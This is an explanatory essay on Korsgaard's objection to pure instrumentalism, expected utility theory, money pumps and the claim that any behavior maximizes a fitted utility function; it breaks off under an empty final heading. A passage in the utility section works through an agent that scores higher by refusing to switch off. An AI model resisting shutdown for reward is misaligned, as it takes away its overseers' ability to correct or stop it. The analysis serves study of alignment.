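# Korsgaard's objection to pure instrumentalism and the claim that any behavior maximizes some utility function

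## What do instrumentalism and expected utility theory say?

Instrumentalism is the view that practical reason, or reasoning about what to do, requires only that people take suitable means to their ends, whatever those ends are. An end is something a person aims at for its own sake. Expected utility theory is a related mathematical theory on which a rational agent chooses the option with the best average result, as judged by the agent's own preferences. Under both theories, no single aim is irrational in itself.

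Instrumentalism and expected utility theory face much the same objection. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that if reason only requires people to take the means to their ends, and their ends are whatever they turn out to pursue, then nobody can violate that requirement. Critics of expected utility theory point out that any behavior maximizes some utility function. To judge either objection, we need to know what the theories require and what an agent that failed to meet those requirements would look like.

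### Instrumentalism and its source in Hume

Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It is rational for him to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around other smokers, and irrational to take no means to his end. Hardly anyone disputes this. Instrumentalists add that there is nothing more to practical rationality. Fehige (2001) sums up the view in *Instrumentalism* by saying that only the choice of means, not the ends themselves, can be more or less rational. So an instrumentalist can criticize a smoker who intends to quit but keeps buying cigarettes, but not one who wants to smoke and wants nothing that smoking would spoil.

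The significance of this depends, as Fehige says, on what an end is. Fehige proposes, roughly, that a state of affairs matters to a person if she would be pleased when she fully pictured it. On that account, her ends are a fact about her feelings, and she can act against them. She could not act against her ends if having an end were only behaving in a certain way.

The usual source for instrumentalism is *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise* by the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions," he wrote there, and by passions he meant desires as well as emotions. He argued that a belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but a passion doesn't represent anything, so it cannot contradict truth or reason. When he is angry, he says, his anger no more refers to some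 further object than his being thirsty does, or his being more than five foot high. He concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or to choose what one admits is one's lesser good.

Hume allowed that people call a passion unreasonable when someone fears or hopes for a thing that does not exist, or chooses means that won't achieve his end because he has misjudged causes and effects. But he held that, strictly speaking, only the judgment is unreasonable, and that the passion ends as soon as the person sees his mistake. Someone who longs for a fruit, for example, stops wanting it once he is convinced that it does not taste as good as he supposed.

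Taken strictly, Hume's view falls short of instrumentalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) illustrates the difference with a case from the philosopher John Broome. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames kill him. None of his beliefs is false, yet something has plainly gone wrong with him as an agent, and Hume cannot say what. Many philosophers therefore read Hume as a skeptic about all practical reason, though others disagree. Instrumentalists accept his claim about ends but add that the man is making a mistake.

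### Having reason and being coherent

Calling someone irrational may mean either that he had reason to act differently or that his attitudes do not fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. When he forms the intention to press the button, his attitudes fit together perfectly. He ought to press it if reasons come from desires, but presumably not if they come from what is valuable. Ordinary mistakes can also show the difference. A woman who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin is coherent in reaching for the bottle, but on most views she has no reason to drink what is in it.

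Instrumentalism is easiest to defend as a claim about coherence. Way distinguishes it from the desire-based view, on which a person's reasons depend on her desires. An instrumentalist need only hold that the principles connecting means and ends are the only principles of practical rationality, and those principles can be about whether a person's means and ends fit together.

A person is instrumentally irrational if, at the same time, she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend the means. Suppose, to take Way's example, that a student intends to pass a class and believes that she can do so only by cheating. It would be odd if she could make it true that she ought to cheat just by intending to pass. Several philosophers avoid this result by reading the instrumental requirement as a ban on the combination of attitudes. The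 student can then satisfy it by cheating, by giving up the intention to pass, or by dropping the belief that she has to cheat. This reading has its own problems, and Way mentions that it is hard to say why anyone should comply with the requirement so understood. It is also awkward for instrumentalists, because a person who drops her end no longer violates the requirement. To show that someone was instrumentally irrational, one must therefore show that she still had the end when she failed to act on it.

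### From ends to utility functions

Expected utility theory deals with a whole system of preferences. In a simple example, a machine owns an apple and a dollar. Each morning a trader offers to swap the machine's fruit for a different one, and the machine accepts or refuses.

The machine's history is the full sequence of offers it has seen and answers it has given. Its policy is a rule for what it does after every possible history, including histories that will never occur. "Accept the first offer and refuse every later one" is a policy. A world state is how things are at one moment, such as an apple in the tray and a dollar in the till, without any record of how they got that way. Different histories can lead to the same world state. The machine ends with an apple and a dollar if it refuses a banana on Monday and a cherry on Tuesday, or if it takes the banana on Monday and swaps it back for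 an apple on Tuesday, free of charge.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If the outcomes are world states, any utility function has to give the machine's two ways of spending Monday and Tuesday the same number. If the outcomes are whole histories, the numbers can differ, and the machine can prefer having traded to not having traded even though it ends up owning the same things either way.

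When an agent does not know what its choice will lead to, the theory weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, considers whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. She gives the year a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, and staying at home a utility of 100. If the boat has an even chance of being seaworthy, the expected utility of going is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is more than 100, so she should go.

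### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The boat example gives numbers without explaining where they come from. A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 shows how such numbers can be derived, starting only from preferences.

The agent has preferences over lotteries. A lottery yields each of several outcomes with a given probability, and an outcome that is certain also counts as a lottery. A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as good as A, A ≺ B means that it strictly prefers B, and A ~ B means that it is indifferent. {pA, (1−p)B} is the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The theorem concerns four conditions, or axioms.

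- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. The agent can compare everything with everything.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. The preferences do not run in a circle.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, then for some probability p, {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B. Some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the thing in the middle.
- Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≼ B exactly when {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}. Mixing the same third thing into both sides does not change which side the agent prefers.

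Continuity looks like the most questionable of the four axioms. Many people think no chance of death, however small, would be worth taking for $10. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

Now take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that for any lotteries L and M

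L ≼ M exactly when EU(L) ≤ EU(M),

where EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ), the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by the probabilities that L gives them. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. If u does the job, so does a·u + b for any positive a, and nothing else does.

The encyclopedia shows how to build such a function using three holiday destinations. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We assign Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1, then offer her a lottery between those two and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she finds the lottery exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, the utility of Bangkok is 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5, it would be 4. These numbers represent which gambles she would take, and we can assign them without measuring how strongly she desires each destination.

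The theorem starts from an agent's preferences and constructs a utility function out of them, although the phrase "maximizes expected utility" suggests an agent that already has a utility function and tries to score as highly on it as it can. Some decision theorists hold that utility is nothing more than this construction, and Thoma spells out what then becomes of the advice to maximize it. If your preferences satisfy the axioms, you need only act on them, and if they don't, you have no utility function to maximize. Such a theorist can therefore ask only that your preferences satisfy the axioms.

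Other theorists take utility to be something real, such as the strength of a desire. They can compare an agent's choices with its desires and find that the two disagree. But they need a way to identify those desires that does not rely on the theorem. Thoma notes that the existence of a utility function representing someone's preferences does not show that the function captures what she actually wants.

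So the link to instrumentalism is looser than it appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that expected utility theory seems to prescribe both consistent preferences and a preference for the means to one's ends. Theorems of this type make the two look like a single requirement, but there are many ways of being consistent, and perhaps not all of them amount to taking the means to one's ends.

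### The money pump

The theorem does not show that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms. Showing that requires a further argument. The best-known one is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent finds individually acceptable but that leaves it with less than it started with.

Suppose the machine with the apple prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, each time strongly enough to pay a cent for the fruit it prefers. These preferences break transitivity, and no utility function can represent them, because the number for apples would have to be higher than itself. The trader offers a cherry for the apple, then a banana for the cherry, then an apple for the banana. Each time, the machine prefers the fruit on offer, so it pays a cent and swaps. After three swaps it has an apple again but is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

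Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses arguments of this kind to defend each of the axioms of expected utility theory, not just transitivity. In its example, an academic with cyclic preferences among job contracts pays the dean $20 per swap and has lost $60 after three swaps. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) constructs a pump to answer the objection that a machine with some foresight would anticipate the third trade and refuse the first.

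The argument is appealing because it judges the machine only by what the machine cares about, not by an outside standard such as whether cherries are bad for it. If the machine had refused all three offers, it would have the same apple and three more cents, and it cares about cents. Its strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none.

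A coherence argument generalizes from this case to the conclusion that an agent whose preferences break certain consistency rules will do worse by its own standards, so a capable agent will follow those rules. Writers on artificial intelligence have used such arguments to predict that sufficiently advanced systems will behave like expected utility maximizers. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* lays out this reasoning to argue against it.

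All of this assumes that we could tell when an agent had broken a rule. But if preferring one thing to another just means choosing it, then every agent that has to choose satisfies completeness automatically, and the axiom forbids nothing. The other rules may have the same problem. The man on the windowsill is incoherent only if he still intends to live while he sits there singing, and an observer who goes by his behavior alone might conclude that he no longer does. The machine has lost something by its own standards only if it preferred the three cents to an afternoon of swapping fruit. If an agent's ends are whatever its conduct suggests, it is unclear what could count as breaking these rules.

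## Why does Korsgaard think pure instrumentalism rules out mistakes?

Philosophers argue about whether practical reason requires anything beyond taking the means to one's ends, such as morality or prudence (concern for one's own long-term good). Few ask why it requires taking those means, a requirement called the instrumental principle. Korsgaard (1997) asks this question in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* and rejects the answers of both rationalists and empiricists. She thinks rationalists cannot explain how the principle motivates anyone. Empiricists, who follow Hume, can easily explain this because they start from what people desire, but she thinks they cannot explain how the principle could guide anyone. Her argument against the empiricists has six steps.

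1. A principle is a norm for a person only if she could violate it.
2. To violate the instrumental principle, she must have an end, know what means it requires, and not take them although she could.
3. Her end is whatever she wants most, and what she does shows what she wants most.
4. So if she does not take the means to something, she did not want it most, and it was not her end.
5. So she cannot violate the instrumental principle.
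6. So the principle is not a norm for her and cannot guide her.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps, and the description of a violation is hard to dispute. So an instrumentalist must deny either that a norm has to be possible to violate or that a person's conduct determines what their ends are.

Korsgaard accepts that people often fail to get what they want. In a lecture, *The Myth of Egoism* (1999), she imagines a woman who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, believing it is vodka. The woman has made a factual error, but her action makes sense given what she believes, and there is nothing wrong with her will. To be practically irrational, she would have to violate a principle of practical reason. Korsgaard argues that if every apparent failure to take the means to an end is either an error like hers or a sign that the person did not want the end, then the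 instrumental principle merely describes how people respond to beliefs about means and ends.

A description of that kind cannot explain what "ought" means in advice. If it were all we had, telling someone with a bad tooth that he ought to see a dentist would only be predicting that he will go once he understands the situation. It would be like saying that a man who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. If he is not home, our prediction has failed, but he has not broken a rule of reason. This is true even if such predictions are usually right. Korsgaard says that if people reliably cried and stamped their feet when criticized, we would not conclude that reason requires them to do so.

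### Howard and the needle

The blog post *Korsgaard 03* (Atheist Ethicist, 2018) retells a case from the 1997 paper. Howard needs a medical treatment but refuses it because he is afraid of needles. Suppose he will die without the injection and says he wants to live. We can describe his refusal in three ways.

Howard may have a false belief, for instance that his illness will clear up by itself. Or his end may have changed. He might have stopped caring whether he lives, but more likely he still wants to live and, with the needle in front of him, wants even more to avoid it. Or he may be making a mistake by failing to have the injection even though living is still his preferred end and he knows that nothing else will save him.

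A pure instrumentalist can recognize the false belief if she can find out what Howard believes from something other than his refusal. For example, she can show him the test results and see whether he still refuses. If he understands them and still refuses, she has to decide whether his end has changed or he is making a mistake. His beliefs and behavior are the same in both cases, which differ only in what he most wants when he refuses. If his refusal determines what he most wants, she must always conclude that his end has changed.

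Howard's protest that he wants to live will not change her verdict, since she can take it as a report of what he wanted before he saw the needle. It also doesn't matter that he would have had the injection if he had not been afraid, because fear may have changed his end. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who denies that prudence is a requirement of reason has to say that fear determines which end Howard prefers, and that he is not being irrational.

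### Must a norm be violable?

Korsgaard takes the demand from Kant, who held that imperatives apply only to a will that does not always do what it recognizes as good. Lavin (2004) distinguishes three versions of this demand in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*.

- The logical version: there is some kind of action that would violate the principle if the agent did it.
- The weak imperatival version: the agent must also be able to do it, for whatever reason.
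- The strong imperatival version: the agent must be able to do it through a genuinely practical error, and not just because of a defect in her reasoning about the facts.

How strong a version Korsgaard needs depends on how the instrumentalist states the principle. If it requires people to take means that will in fact work, the woman with the vinegar violates it, because nobody can make a martini out of vinegar. The principle then satisfies the weak imperatival version, so Korsgaard can object only by insisting on the strong one. But if the principle only requires people to take what they believe to be the means, and their conduct settles what their ends are, no conceivable action would violate it, and even the logical version rules it out.

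Lavin rejects the strong version because it implies that no principle of practical reason is a norm for a perfectly rational agent, who could not make a practical error. He also thinks it undermines Korsgaard's own theory. Korsgaard holds that agents are committed to the principles of practical reason because following them is part of what it is to act. Lavin argues that if being able to violate them were equally part of what it is to act, we could no longer derive a commitment to follow them.

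Fix argues in *The Error Condition* that these objections also count against the weak imperatival version, since someone who acts wrongly because of a false belief is not perfect either. Fix's solution is to deny that agents have a separate capacity for making errors. Someone who tries to add 36 and 18 and gets 2 has exercised her capacity to add, but badly. She does not need a second capacity for getting sums wrong. If that is right, Korsgaard can keep the link between norms and the possibility of error without making violating norms part of what it is to act.

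In some ordinary cases, people also follow norms that they cannot break. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, uses the example of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed that they were giving electric shocks to another person. A participant who refuses to increase the shock because he will not harm an innocent person is guided by the norm against harming the innocent, even though the shocks were fake and he could not have harmed anyone.

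Hubin suggests a better account of what makes a norm empty. In Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, a king boasts that even the sun obeys him. When the prince asks for a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises to command one at about twenty to eight that evening. Nobody disobeys this king, but he has no authority, because he fits his commands to what would have happened anyway. A perfectly rational agent, by contrast, acts as the norm requires because she follows it, and we can say what breaking it would involve.

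This gives Korsgaard a first premise she can defend, that a norm cannot get its content from the conduct it governs. If Howard's refusal makes avoiding the needle his end, what the instrumental principle requires of him depends on what he does, just as the king's commands depend on the almanac. Hubin agrees that such a principle would be trivial, and thinks Korsgaard would probably accept the revision. He disagrees with her about whether instrumentalists have to define ends that way.

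### Must we read ends off the act?

Korsgaard believes Hume defined a person's ends by her conduct, because he identified her end with what she wants most and appeared to judge what she wants most by what she does. Hubin doubts this, because Hume accepted that people choose ineffective means, which he could hardly have done if he thought conduct always reveals ends. But Hume was speaking of people who misjudge causes and effects, so he allowed only for errors like the one about the vinegar. He has no more grounds for criticizing Howard, who has misjudged nothing, than for criticizing the man singing on the windowsill of the burning hotel.

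Whatever Hume himself thought, his followers can say that an end is a lasting state of a person, and that a single action is only one piece of evidence about it. Hubin's example is Amelia, who keeps saying things that start fights with her overbearing mother. She says them voluntarily, but she does not want the fights, so she has a reason to stop. In a variation, Amelia pursues harmony with her mother because she hopes it will lead to a healthier relationship, but only standing up to her mother would achieve that. She is pursuing the wrong thing, given what she values for its own sake.

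The variation is less useful against Korsgaard than it looks, because Hubin concedes that Amelia has not failed in practical rationality if she does not realize that harmony won't work. In that case she is badly informed, like the woman with the vinegar. The original example is closer to what the Humean needs, provided that Amelia knows when she speaks that the remark will start a fight she does not want. She is then in much the same position as Howard.

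Other evidence could also show what Howard's ends are. He may have booked the appointment himself and arranged for a friend to drive him. He might gladly take a pill that did the same job. He may regret his refusal soon afterwards. If wanting to live is a lasting disposition to do and feel such things, he does not lose it by failing to act on it once.

All this is good evidence that Howard still wants to live, but it doesn't show that he has made a mistake, because he might, for the moment, want even more to avoid the needle. The Humean also needs evidence, apart from his refusal, of which he ranks higher. She may well find it, since he knew about the needle when he booked. But then Howard seems to have two rankings, a settled one and one that lasts as long as he is in the chair, and the Humean has to explain why he should act on the settled one.

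Korsgaard replies to this move in her 1997 paper, where she considers distinguishing what a person "really wants" from what he thinks he wants or wants locally. The distinction helps only if a person ought to do what he really wants even when he is tempted not to, and she thinks this requirement already goes beyond instrumental rationality. She makes a similar point about a heroin addict in her 1999 lecture. In one familiar sense he obviously wants the heroin. Someone who says he doesn't really want it, because it will ruin his life, is relying on a view about what it is rational to want. She writes that a desire that has to give way for the sake of a person's overall happiness seems to have "some right to protest."

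Hubin could answer that Howard's aversion to needles is not an end. He discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who is simply disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. Quinn could not see how this disposition gives the man any reason to turn on radios. Hubin agrees, and adds that someone who tends to fall asleep at department meetings does not thereby value sleeping at them. Howard's fear might likewise drive him from the clinic without his valuing the avoidance of needles for its own sake. In that case, living is his only relevant end, and he has failed to take the means to it. But this answer does not cover someone in Howard's position who sincerely hates injections and counts avoiding them as worth something. For that person, the question of which ranking to follow remains.

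### Do ends need norms of their own?

Korsgaard sees one other way to separate ends from conduct: defining a person's ends as the things he has reason to want. This openly abandons instrumentalism, because it makes ends subject to reason. She thinks that appealing to what he really wants abandons it too, so she concludes that reason can require people to take the means to their ends only if it also requires them to adopt certain ends.

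Hubin finds the objection to "real" wants puzzling. Humeans already believe that a person ought to pursue what he really wants, so they don't go beyond their theory by saying so. He suspects that Korsgaard is instead worried about the Humean claim that reasons come from a person's desires or values. Everyone can agree that if there is a reason to bring about an end, there is a reason to take the means, but this further claim is not about means.

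To defend the further claim, Hubin borrows from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A statute is valid if it satisfies its legal system's most basic rule. That rule is neither valid nor invalid, and it has its role because people accept it. Similarly, Hubin says, an action is rationally advisable if it stands in the right relation to what the agent ultimately values, and those values are neither advisable nor inadvisable in themselves. He accepts that this makes rational advisability modest, and he would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons their values give them.

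Hubin's reply shows that an instrumentalist can explain where reasons come from without requiring anyone to have particular ends. It does not explain why Howard is still bound by an end once he is frightened. Korsgaard's account of this distinguishes willing an end from wanting it. To will an end is to set yourself to bring it about, which includes setting yourself to use the means. She thinks the principles of practical reason describe what people do insofar as they will anything, much as the rules of English grammar describe what people do insofar as they speak English.

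Korsgaard says in the lecture that you are not willing an end at all unless you determine yourself to use the means. Howard does not determine himself to have the injection, so the original difficulty seems to return: he does not will to live and has violated nothing. Korsgaard (2024) answers in *How We Can Be Free* that hypothetical imperatives, such as "if you will to be healthy, you ought to exercise," would not be imperatives if we could not fail to conform to them. Taking the means is a standard that belongs to willing, and not every attempt at willing meets it. On this account, Howard is trying to will his recovery and doing it badly.

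The kind of instrumentalist Korsgaard criticizes in her lecture thinks that addiction clouds the addict's judgment, so that he takes the drug falsely believing that it is consistent with his happiness. Korsgaard thinks that the addiction damages his self-control directly, and that he makes up the belief to hide this failure from himself. People who act on a post-hypnotic suggestion similarly invent reasons for what they did. If Howard says that injections rarely work anyway, we can ask whether he believed this before he saw the needle or came up with it afterwards.

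But a Humean could accept much of this story. She could say that Howard intends to live, that this intention persists while he sits in the chair, and that fear stops him from acting on it. So why does Korsgaard think we need norms for ends as well?

Korsgaard explains her reason in the 2024 paper, when she replies to an objection. If the means are repugnant enough, people may decide that an end is not worth pursuing, and then they need not take the means. This seems to show that the requirement to take the means depends on desire after all. She replies that a desire only prompts us to consider an action. Willing the end gives us a reason to take the means, but only if we have a reason to will the end. In Kant's theory, as she presents it, that reason comes from duty or from a principle of prudence or self-love.

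An instrumentalist who only cares about coherence can resist this. If the requirement only bans a combination of attitudes, Howard violates it whenever he intends to live, believes that the injection is necessary and does not intend to have it, whether or not he has any reason to live. Korsgaard (2009), in *The Activity of Reason*, objects that requirements of reason guide a person through the activity of thinking and do not merely exclude combinations of attitudes. She compares the ban to a recipe that nobody could cook from. Where the chef should tell you to add salt after frying the tomatoes and mushrooms, he writes only that either you should add salt or you should previously have put in olives by mistake. Korsgaard is right that the ban does little to help Howard decide what to do next, since he could comply by giving up his intention to live, but this does not show that he can't violate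 it.

To criticize Howard for giving up on living when he sees the needle, we need a norm beyond the instrumental principle, but it need not favor any particular end. It could forbid abandoning any intention merely because of a passing fear, and so apply equally to someone who loses her nerve halfway up a climbing wall. Howard's change of mind would then be a failure of reason, without any requirement that people value a long life.

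People probably also don't have to see anything good in an end to be irrational in failing to take the means to it. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, argues against Korsgaard's view that committing oneself to an end is itself a normative stance. A man might believe he ought to end his affair but resolve to meet his lover at the station at six. If he knows he must leave by half past five, still intends to be there, and stays on the sofa, he is irrational in not taking the means to his end, even though he thinks he should not go.

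## How can any behavior be shown to maximize some utility function?

A person's plans and regrets may show that she has an end she is failing to pursue. Such a failure is harder to find with utility functions, because we can assign utilities to outcomes after watching what the agent does. If we choose the utilities so that the agent's behavior maximizes the function, we have a fitted utility function.

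The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives a recipe for one in a 2018 blog post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Suppose we know an agent's whole policy. For any history h and action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets the highest possible score, 1, at every step. So it seems to maximize U, whatever the policy is. Shah uses this to argue that we cannot infer that an AI system has goals from its intelligence and coherence alone.

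### An agent with three choices

An agent goes left (L) or right (R) three times, so there are eight possible histories. Its policy is to go left first and then do the opposite of its last move, which produces left, right, left.

| History | Steps that match the policy | Score for the whole history |
|---|---|---|
| LRL | 3 | 1 |
| LRR | 2 | 0 |
| LLR | 2 | 0 |
| RLR | 2 | 0 |
| LLL | 1 | 0 |
| RLL | 1 | 0 |
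| RRL | 1 | 0 |
| RRR | 0 | 0 |

The middle column adds up Shah's U over the three steps. RLR gets 2, for example, because the agent's first move breaks the policy but each of the next two follows it by reversing the move before. The right-hand column is cruder, giving 1 to the history that the policy produces and 0 to the other seven. LRL scores highest in both columns. If the agent had gone right three times instead, we could have given the 1 to RRR.

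The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem rules out no behavior in this example. Shah's explanation is that most of its axioms are about lotteries, and this agent faces none because it always knows where each action leads. Without lotteries, the axioms require only a consistent ranking of the outcomes. The agent ends up with one history out of eight possible ones, and we can always rank the one it chose above the other seven without creating a cycle.

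Chance does not make it harder to fit a utility function to behavior. Suppose the agent also sees a light that turns red or green at random, and its policy depends on the color. We can assign utility 1 to every history in which all the agent's moves match the policy, whatever colors the light showed, and 0 to every other history. Following the policy then guarantees a utility of 1, and no lottery over these histories can have a higher expected utility.

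### The twitching robot

One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Shah says it could contain an accurate model of the world that has no effect on its movements. Nobody would naturally say that the robot has a goal, and it is hard to see how anyone could exploit it. But its policy is to twitch after every history, so U assigns a point to each twitch, and the robot maximizes U by always twitching.

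But suppose the robot's battery will last for another hundred twitches, and it could recharge by holding still for one step and plugging itself in. An agent that wanted to twitch as many times as possible would plug itself in. The robot instead keeps twitching until the battery dies, so it does not maximize the sum of U over time, which is the total number of twitches.

Shah credits an earlier version of the construction to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). One of that paper's authors identified the flaw in a comment on Shah's post. An agent that collects points step by step can sometimes gain by breaking its policy once. Suppose the policy is to work at step 1 and switch off at step 2. An agent that does so scores 1 + 1 = 2. If it refuses to switch off, it gets nothing for step 2 but can follow the policy for the next eight steps, scoring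 1 + 0 + 8 = 9. The agent therefore scores higher by breaking the policy, even though the function was written to fit it.

Scoring whole histories fixes the problem. In Leike and colleagues' version, the agent gets a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to a chosen set H. If H contains only the histories in which the agent has always followed its policy, an agent that breaks the policy can never get back into H and earns nothing more. With a reward at every step, refusing to switch off earns only the point from step 1, while complying still earns 2. Likewise, the robot gains nothing by plugging itself in, because the later twitches earn nothing. Shah replied that the original version assumed an agent that runs forever, and that either version works for such an agent.

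Leike and colleagues wanted to show that some reward function would lead an agent to behave as its user intends, for example by not resisting shutdown. They were not trying to show that utility maximization is an empty idea. Their H was the set of histories in which the agent behaves well. They also warned that getting such a function into a machine is much harder than proving that it exists, because a system that learns rewards from human feedback may be unable to represent the function or may generalize wrongly from the feedback.

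Because the fitted function scores whole histories, it accounts for what the agent does but not for what the agent would have done in other circumstances. The agent with three choices has a policy for seven situations: one at the start, two after its first move and four after its second. That makes 2⁷ = 128 possible policies, and the 16 that produce LRL all score 1. If the agent somehow went right at the start, it would score 0 whatever it did next, even though its policy specifies a next move.

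A different set of numbers solves both problems. Suppose compliance is worth 1 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/9 at the third, and so on. All the later steps together are then worth at most half as much as the current one, so breaking the policy always lowers the total. In the shutdown case, complying is worth 1 + 1/3, or about 1.33, while refusing is worth less than 1.17 however long the agent keeps running. Following the policy is the single best choice after every history, including those in which the agent has already broken it. We can therefore fit a utility function to a complete policy, as long as the policy never chooses at random.

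### Coin tosses and constant functions

Suppose a robot tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to go left or right. The expected utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of going left and going right, so it cannot be higher than the larger of the two. Tossing the coin is therefore optimal only if left and right are equally good, in which case always going left is optimal too. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) gives the general rule that an optimal policy assigns no probability to any suboptimal action, so there is always an optimal policy that doesn't randomize.

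A fitted function can therefore make a randomizing policy optimal, but not the only optimal policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. No reward function of the standard kind used to train AI agents makes this the only optimal policy.

We can avoid this problem by counting the coin flip as part of what the robot observes. Its policy is then "left after heads, right after tails," which involves no randomness, and we can assign utility 1 to the histories in which it follows that policy. Another of Shah's agents needs no such adjustment. It follows a table that someone filled in at random beforehand, with one action for every possible history. The actions may make no sense, but the agent always takes the same action after the same history.

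Ties also make possible a much lazier fit than Shah's. If every outcome gets the same number, every policy maximizes utility. This is a familiar nuisance in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's rewards from its behavior and which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem of Ng and Russell's about an agent that moves among a finite number of states. Let R be the list of rewards for being in each state. The policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

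(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, under the policy and under action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 by which the agent discounts later rewards. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state under the policy. So the condition is that, from every state, the policy leads to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action would lead to. If all the rewards are zero, the left-hand side is zero for every policy, so the condition always holds. Amin and Singh point out that no number of experiments can rule out this solution.

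Amin and Singh therefore set constant rewards aside. An experimenter who can choose how actions lead from one state to another can then work out the agent's rewards from a fairly small number of environments, up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. But their result assumes that the agent is maximizing rewards that depend only on which state it is in, and not all behavior fits that assumption.

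### What can the numbers depend on?

So far, each outcome has been a whole history. Suppose instead that the agent with three choices is walking along a corridor, and that utility can depend only on where it ends up. It starts at position 0, goes left, right, left, and finishes at −1. A utility function that gives −1 the highest value still fits this behavior, but LLR and RLL now maximize it too, because they also end at −1.

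The next day the agent starts at −2, goes right three times and finishes at 1. It could have finished at −1 instead, just as it could have finished at 1 on the first day. If utility depends only on the final position, the first walk requires −1 to be at least as good as 1, and the second requires the reverse. The two positions must then have equal utility, so if we don't allow ties, no function of the final position fits both walks. A function of whole histories does fit both, because finishing at 1 after starting from −2 is then a different outcome from finishing at 1 after starting from 0.

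Economists use conflicts of this kind to test whether shoppers maximize utility. On Monday, apples cost $1 and bananas cost $2, and a shopper buys one apple and two bananas. On Tuesday, apples cost $2 and bananas cost $1, and she buys two apples and one banana. She spends $5 each day, although the other day's basket would have cost $4.

A constant utility function fits these purchases, as it fits all others. For that reason, Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, say that utility maximization has no testable implications without further restrictions. Suppose that utility always rises with the quantity of either fruit. On Monday, the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket and spent the remaining dollar on a third apple. She didn't, so Monday's basket must be at least as good as three apples and a banana, and therefore better than Tuesday's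 two apples and a banana. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket plus a third banana, so by the same reasoning Tuesday's basket is better than Monday's. No utility function that always rises with quantity can fit both purchases.

The general test works as follows. A shopper reveals that she prefers one basket to another if she buys it when the other costs no more, and she reveals a strict preference if the other costs less. Her purchases fail the test if these preferences form a cycle with at least one strict preference in it. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this is the only way to fail. If a finite list of purchases contains no such cycle, some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits them. (Concave means, roughly, that each extra piece of fruit adds no more utility than the one before.)

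Afriat's function is also a fitted one, and we can write it down for a shopper who passes. Suppose she had bought three apples and one banana on Monday, and one apple and three bananas on Tuesday. She would again have spent $5 each day, but the other day's basket would have cost $7. For a basket of a apples and b bananas, let

U(a, b) = min(a + 2b, 2a + b).

This is the cost of the basket at Monday's prices or at Tuesday's, whichever is lower. On either day, her $5 cannot buy a basket that scores more than 5, and each basket she bought scores exactly 5. We chose this function after seeing what she bought, just as Shah chose U after seeing the policy. Unlike in Shah's case, she could have bought baskets that no such function would fit.

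Dziewulski and colleagues show that the test need only assume that the shopper is never completely satisfied, so that close to any basket there is always another she would like better. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains that if her purchases pass the test, no finite number of them could reveal that her utility function was not continuous, concave and increasing.

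The shopper who fails bought more of the expensive fruit on both days, perhaps because she takes a high price as a sign of quality or enjoys showing off. If utility can depend on prices as well as fruit, her purchases no longer conflict.

### Rewards for single steps

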